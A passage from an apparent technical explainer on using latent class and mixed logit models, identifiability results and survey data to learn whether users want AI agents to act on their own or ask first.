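| 1 | 0.053 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1% |

The average of the middle column, 0.060, is the simulated likelihood of this user's choices.

Each draw represents a possible person, so the model has to use the same draw for all three answers. These four draws then give three "ask" answers in a row a probability of 0.32, mostly because a person at −3 would nearly always answer "ask". With new draws for every answer, the model would treat this consistency as chance, because each "ask" would have an average probability of one half and the sequence a probability of 0.125, the same as any other sequence of three answers.

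The software should also reuse the same underlying random numbers each time the analyst adjusts f. Otherwise, the likelihood varies randomly for reasons unrelated to the adjustment. Real applications need far more than four draws. McFadden and Train report that, in their application to vehicle choice, the standard error of one estimated spread fell from 1.03 with 50 draws to 0.72 with 250.

### Estimating one person's preferences

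The last column of the table above also provides an estimate for the individual user. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of coefficients among people who would make the same choices as person n is

h(β | choices of person n) = [Π_t L_nt(β)] f(β) / P_n

To approximate its average, the analyst weights each draw by its share of the total. The four draws average zero, but the weighted average is −0.88, so this user probably leans towards being asked. The same method works for classes. A user in the 60/40 example who has answered "ask" once has an estimated utility of 0.917 × (−2) + 0.083 × 2, which is −1.67.

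In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) tested how quickly such estimates improve. They simulated customers with known coefficients, which had a variance of 1 across the population, and compared the estimates with the true values.

| Choices observed per customer | Average error in the estimated coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
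| 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.25 |

Ten choices help a good deal, but even fifty leave a noticeable error, and that is with the correct f.

They then applied the method to 361 residential customers who each made 8 to 12 hypothetical choices among four electricity suppliers. Using only the population distribution, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier each customer picked in the last question. Adding each customer's earlier choices raised that average to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 customers but got worse for the other 101, more than a quarter of the sample.

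Individual estimates are a poor way to look for groups. Someone with few choices gets an estimate close to the population average, so the estimates vary less than people do. For the length of an electricity contract, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.318, compared with 0.379 for the population. Cluster analysis can also find groups that aren't in the model, because it can divide estimates into clusters even when there are no gaps between them. Revelt sorted the customers' estimates into five clusters, even though they came from a model in which every coefficient had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

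### How the assumed distribution limits the result

Analysts using a mixed logit usually choose the shape of f in advance, most often a normal distribution (bell curve), and use the data to estimate only its position and width. In *Individual-Level Parameters*, a chapter of the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train (2003) gives the example of anglers choosing between fishing sites. The coefficient for having a campground at the site had an estimated mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, which implies that 53 percent of anglers like campgrounds and 47 percent dislike them.

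That is useful, but a normal distribution has its only peak at the mean, so it would put the largest concentration of anglers close to indifference even if they were divided into two camps. In the 60/40 population, utility has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96. A normal distribution with those values puts 42 percent of users above zero, close to the true 40 percent, but it also puts 38 percent within 1 of indifference, where there are no users. A developer would estimate the size of each group about right but wrongly conclude that over a third of users would hardly mind either default.

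A log-normal distribution allows only positive values, or only negative ones if the analyst reverses the sign. This makes sense for time saved, since few people would rather wait longer for the same result. It can also improve the fit. Revelt and Train tried four combinations of distributions and got the best fit with log-normals for two kinds of variable electricity pricing that customers should logically dislike. But if an analyst assumed a log-normal for the value of being asked first, the model would assign everyone a preference for being asked, no matter how many users chose otherwise. Log-normals also have long tails, which give some people implausibly strong preferences.

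A mixture of two normal distributions can have one peak or two. If the two distributions are equally common and have the same standard deviation, the mixture has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

Train's data show why this matters. In a survey in southern California, 508 recent buyers of new cars ranked three vehicles in each of up to ten questions. One was the conventional car they had bought, and the other two ran on an alternative fuel. The models included a coefficient for how much people preferred the conventional car when everything else was equal. The shares in the table below follow from Train's estimates.

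| Model | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Share preferring the conventional car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logit | −7,885 | None, since everyone has −0.35 |
| One normal per coefficient | −6,318 | 42% |
| Mixture of two normals | −6,231 | 43% |
| Eight classes | −6,254 | 25% |

The ordinary logit fits far worse than the others and doesn't show that some people prefer the conventional car. The mixture has two components of almost equal size, with means of −1.72 and 0.72. These means are only 2.4 apart and each component has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so together they form a single peak and are weak evidence of two opposing groups. The second mean also has a standard error of 0.87, so people in that component might not prefer conventional cars on average.

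In the latent class model, one class, containing 25 percent of buyers, strongly prefers the conventional car, with a coefficient of 2.66. None of the other seven classes has a positive coefficient for it. Train's three models of differing preferences all fit much better than the ordinary logit, but their estimates of the share of buyers who favour conventional cars range from a quarter to over two-fifths. The number of classes is also uncertain. Eight is best by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters heavily, while 25 is the best of those Train tried by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises them less.

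Analysts can also let the data shape f more freely. *Mixed logit with a flexible mixing distribution* (Train, 2016) builds f from polynomials, step functions or splines (curves joined from short pieces). The analyst doesn't have to assume a bell curve, but still has to decide how much detail to allow.

### What the approximation theorem promises

Mixed logit has a reputation for being able to represent almost anything because of a theorem by McFadden and Train. The theorem covers random utility models, in which people choose the option with the highest utility and the analyst can't observe everything that determines that utility. For any such model, some mixed logit matches its choice probabilities as closely as one likes. The technical conditions are mild, mainly that utility is bounded and continuous and that exact ties never happen.

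The theorem guarantees that a good mixed logit exists, but not that an analyst will find it. McFadden and Train point out that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which family of distributions to use or how many terms to include. They also warn that the data may not be enough to determine the model's parameters.

The theorem also doesn't cover the mixed logit that most people fit, in which utility is the sum of each coefficient times its attribute. According to *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022), the flexibility in McFadden and Train's result comes from adding powers and products of the attributes, up to an arbitrarily high degree. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) also distinguishes mixed logit in general from the linear version, which is popular because it has fewer parameters and is easier to estimate. An analyst who fits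 a linear mixed logit with normal coefficients can't use the theorem to defend either the linear utility or the normal distribution.

The bigger problem for someone looking for groups is that the theorem, which concerns choice probabilities, doesn't guarantee that the estimated f will resemble the real distribution of preferences. Train's vehicle models show how different the estimated distributions can be when the fits are similar.

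The theorem doesn't cover all behaviour. Suppose 40 percent of users choose "draft" over "send", and the share choosing "draft" rises to 50 percent once "ask what to write" is added, perhaps because drafting now looks like a sensible compromise. In a random utility model, adding an option can never increase the share of users who choose an existing one, so no mixed logit of this kind could reproduce the result.

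### A model for act-or-ask data

A reasonable model for act-or-ask data would start with four attributes: whether the step is reversible, how much a mistake would cost, how much time acting saves and how many questions the agent would otherwise ask. In a choice between acting and asking, reversibility and the cost of a mistake belong to the task, so they are the same for both options. If the analyst simply added them to the utility of each option, they would cancel out. They matter because they change how attractive acting is compared with asking. For a person in class c and a task of type k, the utility of acting minus the utility of asking is therefore

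u = a_ck + b_c1·R + b_c2·C + b_c3·M + b_c4·Q

R is 1 if the step is irreversible and 0 otherwise. C is the number of hours it would take to repair a mistake, M is the time saved by acting, in units of ten minutes, and Q is the number of questions avoided. The class-by-task term a_ck measures how much people in class c want the agent to act on tasks of type k, apart from the four attributes.

Here are some invented coefficients for two classes.

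| Term | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar changes (a) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emails (a) | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Irreversible step | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Each hour to repair a mistake | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Each ten minutes saved | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Each question avoided | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose a mistake in the email to Maria would take an hour to repair, and sending it without asking saves ten minutes and one question. For class 1, u is −1.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = −2.5, so 8 percent of that class's answers would be "act". For class 2, u is 1.0, which gives 73 percent. For an otherwise identical but reversible calendar change, the figures are 62 percent for class 1 and 73 percent for class 2. The two classes almost agree about the calendar change but strongly disagree about the email. If each class had one value of a for all tasks, the model would have to spread that disagreement over both tasks.

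*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering 45 scenarios, found that people's willingness to delegate depended heavily on the area of life, which is a reason to include task terms. Respondents also distinguished between how much of the work an AI does and who has the final say. Comparing only "send" and "ask what to write" can't separate the two, so it would be better to add "draft and wait for approval" as a third option. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of people new to delegating to agents, used tasks that varied in stakes, reversibility and privacy. The model above leaves out privacy and probably should include it.

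An attribute that has no effect on average can still matter to some people, so dropping it to simplify the model is risky. Revelt and Train dropped such attributes when modeling their electricity data, and suggested this as one reason why some of their predictions got worse. The risk is greater for autonomy, where opposite preferences can cancel out completely.

If every irreversible task in the survey is also one where a mistake would be serious, no model can separate objections to irreversibility from objections to serious mistakes. Each question should state how likely a mistake is, because otherwise a strong reaction to serious mistakes could mean that the respondent expects the agent to make many.

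Coefficients are easier to compare as ratios. For class 1, an irreversible step lowers u by 1.0 and ten minutes saved raises it by 0.3, so acting would have to save about 33 minutes to make up for being irreversible. For class 2, it would have to save about 17 minutes. If the classes differed only in how consistently they answered, all of one class's coefficients would be larger by the same factor and these ratios would match. Comparing the ratios therefore helps to separate a taste difference from a scale difference.

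With three classes and five task types, this model has 29 parameters: nine coefficients per class and two free shares. In a mixed logit version, each person would have their own value of a for every task type, and the analyst would estimate how those values vary and correlate across people. A weak correlation between the values for calendar changes and emails would mean that a person's preference about one is a poor predictor of their preference about the other. Normal distributions would suit the values of a, since people may want either more or less autonomy, and a log-normal would suit the value of time saved. Five task types would need five variances and ten correlations, which is a lot to estimate from a short survey.

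### Choosing between the models

Greene and Hensher fitted both models to the same data, from 274 drivers in New Zealand who each made 16 choices between three types of road. The latent class model had three classes, with 32, 27 and 41 percent of drivers. On two-lane roads, these classes valued an hour of travel time at NZ$3.39, NZ$7.33 and NZ$1.26, for an average of about NZ$3.60 when weighted by class size. The mixed logit gave a mean of NZ$7.36. When the researchers simulated a 50 percent increase in travel time on two-lane roads, the share of drivers choosing those roads fell by 9.3 percentage points in the mixed logit and by 3.0 in the latent class model.

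The latent class model fitted better, but it had more parameters, and the mixed logit used a rather restrictive triangular distribution for travel time. Greene and Hensher considered the comparison inconclusive. If two models of an agent's users differed that much, with one implying that an extra question would drive away three times as many users as the other did, a developer would want to know why before choosing a default.

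Latent class logit is the better choice when a developer can offer only a few settings. Each class is a candidate for one preset, and its share is a rough estimate of how many users might want it. The model also doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of preferences, so it can find a small group with unusual preferences that a bell curve would smooth over. Its main weakness is that it assumes everyone in a class has identical preferences. If preferences vary continuously, the model will still divide people into classes, and the analyst may mistake the classes for distinct groups.

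Mixed logit is better when people differ by degree and the agent can adapt to each of them, for instance by learning how serious a mistake has to be before a particular user wants to be asked. It is also convenient when theory fixes the sign of a coefficient. *MixDPO* (2026) applies mixed logit to language-model training. However, mixed logit with a single normal distribution for each coefficient is a poor tool for finding out whether users fall into separate groups, because the analyst has already assumed they don't.

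An analyst who expects both distinct groups and variation within them can combine the models by giving each class its own distribution of coefficients, as *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* does. The combined model needs considerably more data. With a typical survey of about ten questions per person, fitting a latent class logit and a mixed logit separately and comparing the defaults their results support is probably more useful. If both support the same default, the developer can choose it without deciding which model describes users better.

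## When the data can and cannot reveal groups

In the 60/40 example, 42.4 percent of answers are "act". The share would be the same in a population where every user had the pooled utility of −0.31, so collecting one anonymous answer per user cannot distinguish the two populations, however many users answer. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value. One binary choice per person identifies the overall share of "act" answers, but not whether users differ.

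### Asking the same person twice

Suppose the developer asks every user the same question twice. In the divided population, a user in either class gives the same answer both times with probability

0.881² + 0.119² = 0.79

In the uniform population, the probability is

0.424² + 0.576² = 0.51

The populations now give different data. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this result that doesn't depend on the logit formula. If "act" is scored as +1 and "ask" as −1, the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person gives two different answers, equals half the variance of people's average scores. These rates are 49 and 21 percent in the divided population, but both are 49 percent in the uniform population, so its variance is zero.

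This assumes that people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a uniform population look divided. Putting other questions between the repeated ones helps reduce this problem.

There can also be too little data to detect a difference that is identifiable in theory. With 100 users, the agreement rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so 79 percent is easy to distinguish from 51 percent. If the classes had utilities of −0.5 and +0.5, the rates would be 53 and 50 percent, and the developer would need over 2,000 users for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

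Saravanan and colleagues show that when people must choose between two options, a 50–50 split could mean that everyone wavers, that there are two firm and opposite camps, or that people would rather choose neither. Asking the same people again would reveal the opposite camps, and adding a "no preference" button would reveal the people who wanted neither. A developer needs to do both to tell all three populations apart.

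### Why K classes need 2K − 1 answers

An agreement rate of 79 percent shows that users differ, but not how large the classes are. If half of users chose "act" 5.1 percent of the time and the other half 79.7 percent, the overall share of "act" answers would still be 42.4 percent and the agreement rate still 79 percent. A third answer from each user separates this population from the 60/40 one, because 27.4 percent of users would choose "act" all three times in the 60/40 population, compared with 25.3 percent in the evenly split one.

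In general, identifying K classes requires each person to answer the same question at least 2K − 1 times. With fewer answers, different sets of classes can fit the data equally well. This is because a model with K classes has K rates of choosing "act" and K − 1 free class sizes, which makes 2K − 1 unknowns. If each person answers m times, the data consist of the shares of people who chose "act" 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m times. These m + 1 shares add up to 1, so they contain only m independent numbers.

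*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that a mixture of K such classes with distinct rates is identifiable if and only if there are at least 2K − 1 answers per person. Counting alone doesn't prove the "if" part, that 2K − 1 answers are enough. Two classes need three answers, three need five and four need seven.

Most surveys ask about different tasks instead of repeating one. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali, 2018) proves that 2K − 1 binary questions still suffice if no two classes answer "act" at the same rate on any question. With only 2K − 2 such questions, some populations are impossible to recover.

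A weaker guarantee, "generic" identifiability, allows exceptions as long as they make up a vanishingly small part of all possible populations. By this standard, five different binary questions are enough to identify four classes. Tahmasebi and colleagues warn that the exceptions include populations where some classes respond identically to a question, which may be common in practice. For example, if everybody is happy for an agent to move calendar entries, more questions about calendars won't help find the classes.

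*Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) points out that repeated answers aren't the only way to identify groups. A logit model applies the same coefficients to many questions, so varying the attributes can supply some of the missing information. The analyst must then assume that the utility formula is right.

### Separating people from tasks

Differences between tasks could also produce the 42.4 percent. Suppose all users have the same utility for acting, which is −2 on 60 percent of tasks and +2 on the other 40 percent. Asking the same user twice about the same task doesn't distinguish this case from the divided population, because the two answers would match 79 percent of the time in both. The developer has to compare several kinds of answer pairs to tell them apart.

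| Pair of answers | Users differ | Tasks differ | Each user differs by task | Everyone at −0.31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same person, same task | 79% | 79% | 79% | 51% |
| Same person, two random tasks | 79% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Two people, same task | 51% | 79% | 51% | 51% |
| Two people, two random tasks | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

Each figure is the chance that the two answers match. In the fourth column, every combination of user and task has its own utility, with the same 60/40 split. No single row distinguishes all four explanations, but the rows together do.

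To fill in the table, a developer must ask each person about several tasks, ask several people about each task, and ask some questions twice. Usage records seldom have this structure, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. If cautious users delegate only their calendars and bold users also delegate emails, the approval rate for emails may be high just because only bold users delegate them.

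### One choice among three options

Collecting several answers from each person may be impractical. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) argues that one answer per person can be enough to reveal groups if each person chooses among three options instead of two.

The paper first shows that pairwise comparisons can hide groups of users. If utility is linear and half of users have coefficients β while the other half have −β, their preferences cancel out, and each option gets 50 percent of the choices in every comparison.

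In the 60/40 population, the 40 percent who favour acting likewise cancel out an equal share of those who favour asking, leaving a net 20 percent in favour of asking. One pairwise choice per person therefore can't distinguish this population from one in which 20 percent want the agent to ask and 80 percent are indifferent.

Now add drafting as a third option, with a utility halfway between asking and sending. The populations no longer match.

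| Population | Ask | Draft | Send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% at −2 and 40% at +2 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 32.0% |
| 20% at −2 and 80% indifferent | 40.0% | 31.6% | 28.5% |

People with firm preferences in either direction tend to avoid the middle option, so how often people choose it helps show how common firm preferences are. A choice between only asking and sending doesn't show this.

Chidambaram and colleagues take their general result from a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues. For the linear logit model, one choice per person from an unlimited number of people identifies the whole distribution of coefficients if:

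- there are at least three options;
- the features of every option vary throughout an open set containing zero, so that they can take any value close to zero in every direction;
- people's coefficients are independent of the features they see;
- the average of ‖β‖^l, written m_l, is finite for every l ≥ 1, and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l is infinite.

The last requirement, the Carleman condition, rules out distributions with very heavy tails. Normal distributions satisfy it but log-normals don't, so the theorem wouldn't cover a model in which the value of time saved is log-normally distributed.

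Act-or-ask data would often fail the other conditions too. "Irreversible" is a yes-or-no feature, so it can't take every value near zero. Independence is plausible when a researcher assigns questions at random, but not when users pick their own tasks. A third option is worth adding, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer can recover the groups.

The paper also overstates the case against pairwise comparisons. According to its abstract, they are insufficient with any finite amount of data per user, but the proof covers only one comparison per user. Asking each user the same question twice would distinguish the users at −2 and +2 in the paper's counterexample from indifferent users, because users at −2 and +2 would give the same answer both times in 79 percent of cases and indifferent users in only 50 percent.

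Chidambaram and colleagues also developed EM-DPO, a training method that combines the EM algorithm with DPO to train one copy of a language model for each class. In one test, each simulated user had one of three invented personalities and chose the phrase that suited them best from two or three options. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. The table shows how often the best copy for each group picked the answer that the group preferred.

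| Training method | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the true groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using three options instead of two helped both of the opposite groups, but closed only about a quarter of the gap between ordinary DPO and training with the true groups. Some of the improvement may not come from identification, since a choice among three options conveys more information than a choice between two. The experiment also didn't meet the theorem's condition on features, because the phrases had trait scores of only −1, 0 or +1.

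In a second test, 1,500 simulated users from four countries each answered 32 pairwise questions based on opinion polls. Compared with ordinary DPO, EM-DPO was 2.9 percentage points more accurate for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, but 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. It made the models favour the preferred answers more strongly in all four countries.

### Rankings of a fixed set of options

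A developer might instead ask each user to rank the same few behaviours. The standard model for such data, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of logit choices. A person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those left, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, worked out when full rankings from an unlimited number of people identify k classes over m options:

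- If m is 2k − 1 or less, the model is not identifiable.
- Two classes are identifiable if m is at least 4.
- If m is at least 6 and k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, the model is generically identifiable. The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so eight options allow up to six classes.

Two classes therefore can't be reliably recovered from rankings of sending, drafting and asking. For example, suppose everyone likes drafting and asking equally, and users differ only in how much they like sending, as in the construction in Zhao and colleagues' proof.

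| Population | Class sizes | How often each class ranks "send" first | "Send" ranked first, second and last overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% and 80% | 20% and 60% | 52.0%, 29.3% and 18.7% |
| B | 70% and 30% | 40% and 80% | 52.0%, 29.3% and 18.7% |

Each ranking appears as often in population A as in population B. Yet in A, a fifth of users like sending less than either alternative, while in B everyone likes sending best. A developer could not tell from the rankings, however many they collected, whether the reluctant fifth exists.

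This doesn't contradict the theorem about three options, which needs features that vary from one question to the next, because Zhao and colleagues' result is about people ranking the same fixed options. Adding a fourth behaviour, such as sending the email and then notifying the user, would be enough to identify two classes. People needn't always rank all four. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), single choices from sets of two, three and four options are enough.

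Zhao and colleagues point to an analysis that divided Irish voters into four blocs using their rankings of five presidential candidates. Four blocs aren't identifiable from rankings of five candidates, so quite different blocs might fit the ballots equally well. Zhao and colleagues don't show that such an alternative exists, only that the analysts should have checked for one.

### Choosing the number of classes

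Even when the classes are identifiable, the analyst has to decide how many to include. Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so BIC adds a penalty for extra parameters:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + p × ln(n)

where p is the number of parameters and n the sample size. Lower is better. In the act-or-ask model with nine coefficients per class, another class adds ten parameters. With 500 people, it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 31 to lower the BIC. If the analyst sets n to the number of answers, and each person gave ten, the hurdle rises to 43.

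An analyst can use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether adding a class improves the fit more than chance would. The usual chi-squared tables don't work here, because a class of size zero has no meaningful coefficients. In the bootstrap version, the analyst instead simulates many datasets from the fitted model with K classes, fits models with K and K + 1 classes to each, and checks whether the improvement in the real data is larger than in nearly all the simulated datasets.

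Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén (2007), in *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis*, compared methods for choosing the number of classes on simulated samples of 200, 500 and 1,000. BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrap test was very consistent across the types of model they tried. This is good evidence for using both when classes exist, but both only compare the models that the analyst supplies. If preferences vary continuously, every model with a limited number of classes is wrong, and with a large enough sample both methods will keep favouring another class.

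The number of groups also depends on the rest of the model. In the Irish data, described in *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), BIC selects three blocs when the model has no covariates, but four when voters' age and satisfaction with the government help to predict which bloc they belong to. Both models use rankings from the same 1,083 people.

Validation data don't necessarily reveal the correct number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues used them to choose four groups for both datasets, although they had built one of the datasets from three personalities.

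### Classes in a population without groups

If users' rates of choosing "act" are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the users don't form groups. When each of them answers the same question three times, a quarter will choose "act" zero times, a quarter once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. Two classes of equal size, one choosing "act" 21.1 percent of the time and the other 78.9 percent, would produce exactly the same proportions.

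With five answers, the populations come apart.

| Number of "act" answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread population | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Two classes | 15.3% | 20.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 15.3% |

But a model with three classes would fit the evenly spread population's five answers perfectly. The rule that K classes need 2K − 1 answers assumes that there are K classes. Testing that assumption requires more answers or more structure from the attributes.

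Psychologists face a similar problem with growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that a two-class model can fit skewed data from a single population better than a one-class model. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* traces such mistakes to the method being used both to find real subgroups and to approximate an oddly shaped distribution. A good fit may only mean that the classes approximate the distribution well.

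Growth mixture models usually allow a bell curve within each class, so false classes appear only when the data are skewed or otherwise depart from normality. A standard latent class logit assumes that everyone in a class has the same preferences, so even a perfect bell curve of preferences will produce extra classes. Skew can also add a small class in the long tail that looks like a distinct minority.

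### Strong preferences, steady answers and careless clicks

A scale difference can also produce separate classes. If one class's coefficients are all twice another's, its members may care more or just choose more consistently. Hess and Rose show in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices identify only the product of scale and taste, so both explanations fit equally well.

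Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, extend the argument to latent class models, including "scale-adjusted" versions meant to separate differences in consistency from differences in preference. These versions let people within a class differ by a multiplier common to all their coefficients. With three classes and two multipliers, the model has six classes with restrictions on their coefficients, so it may fit better than an ordinary three-class model whether or not people differ in consistency.

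Users may dislike both irreversible actions and mistakes that take hours to repair because they are cautious in general. Differences in caution between users would make the two coefficients rise and fall together, and so would differences in how consistently users choose. A mixed logit can estimate the combined correlation, but not how much of it comes from each source.

Comparing ratios of coefficients between classes, such as how many minutes saved would make up for an irreversible step, can still reveal a difference in taste. But classes with matching ratios may not care equally strongly, and that matters to a developer who wants to maximise average utility.

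Careless respondents can form a class of their own. Someone who clicks at random has coefficients near zero and looks like a user who doesn't mind what the agent does. Someone who always clicks the left button looks like a user who strongly prefers the agent to act without asking, if "act" is always on the left. Randomising the positions would make that person look indifferent instead, which is less misleading but still wrong.

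Outside information can help tell these people apart. Hess and Rose accept that scale can be modelled from measurements of respondents or the choice setting, and that additional measurements may allow separate estimates. For act-or-ask data, an analyst could record response times and include a few factual questions about the scenario.

### Checks an analyst can run

A useful test of whether the classes improve predictions is to hide some of each person's choices, estimate the classes from the remaining data, and use each person's posterior class probabilities to predict the hidden answers. In the 60/40 example, the pooled model would predict a fifth answer correctly 58 percent of the time, while a latent class model given four answers would be correct about 86 percent of the time. If the classes don't improve predictions, there is little reason to build settings around them.

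Better predictions show that people differ in a stable way, but a mixed logit might predict just as well without any classes. Holding out a whole type of task is also useful. If classes estimated from choices about calendars and emails can't predict choices about purchases, they don't reflect general attitudes to autonomy.

A second sample tests whether the classes arose by chance in the first. The analyst should refit the model from scratch, match the classes by their coefficients and compare their sizes. A class that disappears was probably noise or too small to estimate. But false classes can replicate too. The evenly spread population would produce two classes of about 21 and 79 percent every time a researcher collected three answers per person.

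Researchers can test for lasting differences between people without relying on any model of classes by repeating a few questions, with other questions in between and the answer buttons swapped. If one person's answers to the same question differ about as often as two people's answers do, the data give little support for lasting differences. Swapping the buttons also identifies people who always click the same side.

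The most direct test for false classes is to check whether a continuous distribution would produce them too. The analyst fits a mixed logit, simulates new answers from it using the same questions and number of people, and fits the latent class model to the simulated data. If similar classes appear, with a similar improvement in fit, the original classes aren't evidence of separate groups. The mixed logit should allow preferences to be correlated and skewed, since a latent class model can easily fit better than a badly chosen normal distribution.

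Classes that fail this test may still summarize continuous preferences conveniently, but that also needs checking. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) found that in growth models, discrete groups approximate continuous variation well only under fairly narrow conditions, and can do worse with small samples or when people vary in many ways at once. An analyst who plans to use the classes as presets should therefore calculate how far each preset is from the preferences the mixed logit predicts for its users.

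## Survey evidence on how much people want agents to do

To check whether users fall into groups, an analyst needs several answers from each person about clearly described tasks. Most polls about agents collect only one or two answers per person, often about agents in general. In a few academic surveys, each person answered questions about many tasks. These surveys are much more useful, although the researchers weren't looking for groups of users.

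### What polls measure

Poll results depend heavily on whether people are asked about delegating a task or about letting the agent finish it alone. Three in four UK adults told the research company Attest they would hand AI financial tasks, but few would let an assistant move their savings or trade investments (Ingham, 2026, *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*). In a survey of 25,590 people, 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself (cited in Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026, *Preference Is Not Permission*).

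Questions that mention approval tend to get cautious answers. In December 2025, YouGov found that 72 percent of UK adults wouldn't trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. In October 2026, the market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults about ten common activities. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half wouldn't let an agent do any of the ten without checking first. Even for the most popular activity, adding items to a shopping list, only 25 percent would let an agent act without checking.

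Up to half of the Australian respondents would let an agent do at least one activity, but only a quarter would let it handle the shopping list. If people differed only in how cautious they were, everyone willing to hand over anything would hand over the shopping list. Unless many of the rest were unsure, people disagree about which tasks are safe to hand over, as well as about how many.

Conjointly also found that 51 percent wouldn't consider using a personal agent, while 26 percent would and 23 percent were unsure. If the 51 percent are mostly the same people as the half who wouldn't let an agent do anything alone, then nearly everyone open to using an agent would let it do something alone. If the two answers are unrelated, about half of potential users wouldn't let it do anything alone. The totals fit both possibilities, so they can't tell a developer which one to assume when choosing a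 default.

Headlines can also combine people who want different things. In a Censuswide poll of 2,000 UK adults, 84 percent wouldn't give agents significant control over their lives, according to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), a summary of TechRadar's report on the poll. Three answers add up to that 84 percent:

- 34 percent would give an agent no control at all.
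- 27 percent would prefer it to prepare actions and wait for approval.
- 23 percent would let it do routine tasks but keep the more important steps for their own approval.

The first group probably won't use an agent, and the other two need different defaults. Age explains some of the difference, since 47 percent of people aged 55 and over refused to give an agent any control. But these groups aren't user classes, because someone who chose "prepare and wait" may have been thinking of their bank account and might let an agent rearrange their calendar.

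The sixth round of Global Dialogues, an international survey series, mentioned a drawback of asking. It surveyed more than a thousand people about high-stakes settings such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred a system that asks before acting, even if that makes it slower. This figure combines three very different kinds of task, and the remaining two in ten may not be the same people for each. The results are feeding into a public deliberation on agents that involves Meta, PayPal and other companies, so the combined figure could influence products.

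### The same people on nine kinds of task

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* has a better design for studying differences. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults with some experience of AI each rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The survey software picked each scenario at random from five in that area. Respondents imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and said how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

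Of the 2,601 answers, 16.0 percent were "none", 17.7 percent "a little", 25.6 percent "a moderate amount", 25.8 percent "a lot" and 15.0 percent "the entire amount". The averages differed by area.

| Area of life | Average answer (0 to 4) |
| --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
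| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

The gap between travel and mental health is large enough to matter when setting a default. But the area of life accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in answers, since the nine area averages have a variance of 0.066 and the individual answers have a variance of about 1.67. The rest comes from differences between people, differences between the five scenarios in each area, combinations of the two, and noise.

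The average for personal finance hides how many answers were at the extremes. In that domain, 18.7 percent of answers were "none" and 17.0 percent were "the entire amount", both above the overall rates. The average was 2.07, almost the same as the overall average of 2.06, which suggests an agent that does a moderate amount of the work. Each respondent rated only one financial scenario, so the extreme answers could reflect differences between people or between scenarios.

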